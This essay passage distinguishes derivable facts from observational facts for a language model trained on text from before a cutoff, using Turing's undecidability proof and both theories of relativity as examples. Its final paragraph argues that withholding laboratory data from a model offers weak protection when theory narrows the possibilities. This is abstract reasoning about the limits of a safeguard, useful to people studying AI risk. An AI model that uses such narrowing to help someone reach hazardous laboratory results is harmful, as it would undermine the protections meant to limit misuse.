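Some of Talkie's failures would remain however large the model was, because they involve facts that someone had to observe or measure. These observational facts differ from derivable facts, which follow from the retained text by reasoning alone. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide for every statement of logic whether it is provable. A strong enough model trained on text from before 1931 could in principle prove this too, since the proof uses no data about the world. It could not derive the number of votes cast in the 1936 US election, because nothing in that text implied the number.

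Scientific theories usually contain some of each. Special relativity seems close to mathematics, because its consequences follow quickly once one assumes that everyone measures the same speed of light. Imagine a clock that ticks each time a pulse of light crosses between two mirrors. If the clock moves sideways at speed v, the pulse has to travel along a longer diagonal path. By Pythagoras' theorem, the time Δt between ticks for someone watching it go past is related to the time Δτ for someone moving with it by

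$$(c\,\Delta t)^2 = (c\,\Delta\tau)^2 + (v\,\Delta t)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta t = \frac{\Delta\tau}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here c is the speed of light. At 60% of that speed, the moving clock takes 1.25 seconds for each second it counts. Any physicist of 1904 could have done this algebra, but algebra could not prove the assumption behind it. Lorentz's theory explained the same measurements while keeping an ether that light moves through. A model trained on the text of 1904 could have proposed relativity without being able to show that it was right.

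General relativity depends even more on later evidence. In 1911, Einstein predicted that the sun would bend starlight about half as much as his finished theory predicted in 1915. Astronomers measured the larger value during an eclipse in 1919. A model with a 1911 cutoff might derive the finished theory and its prediction, but it would not have the astronomers' measurements. The same limit applies to OpenAI's October results on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Even if mathematics shows that a physical theory is consistent, measurements are needed to show that nature follows it.

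Much practical knowledge in laboratory science is observational in the same way, but withholding it may give little protection when theory narrows the possibilities. Suppose a process works under only one of 1,000 equally likely sets of conditions, and general chemistry in the retained text rules out all but eight. The model can only guess among those eight, but someone with a laboratory needs at most eight experiments instead of 1,000. The remaining protection depends on how difficult those experiments are and whether anyone has already published the results where a model with a search tool could find them.
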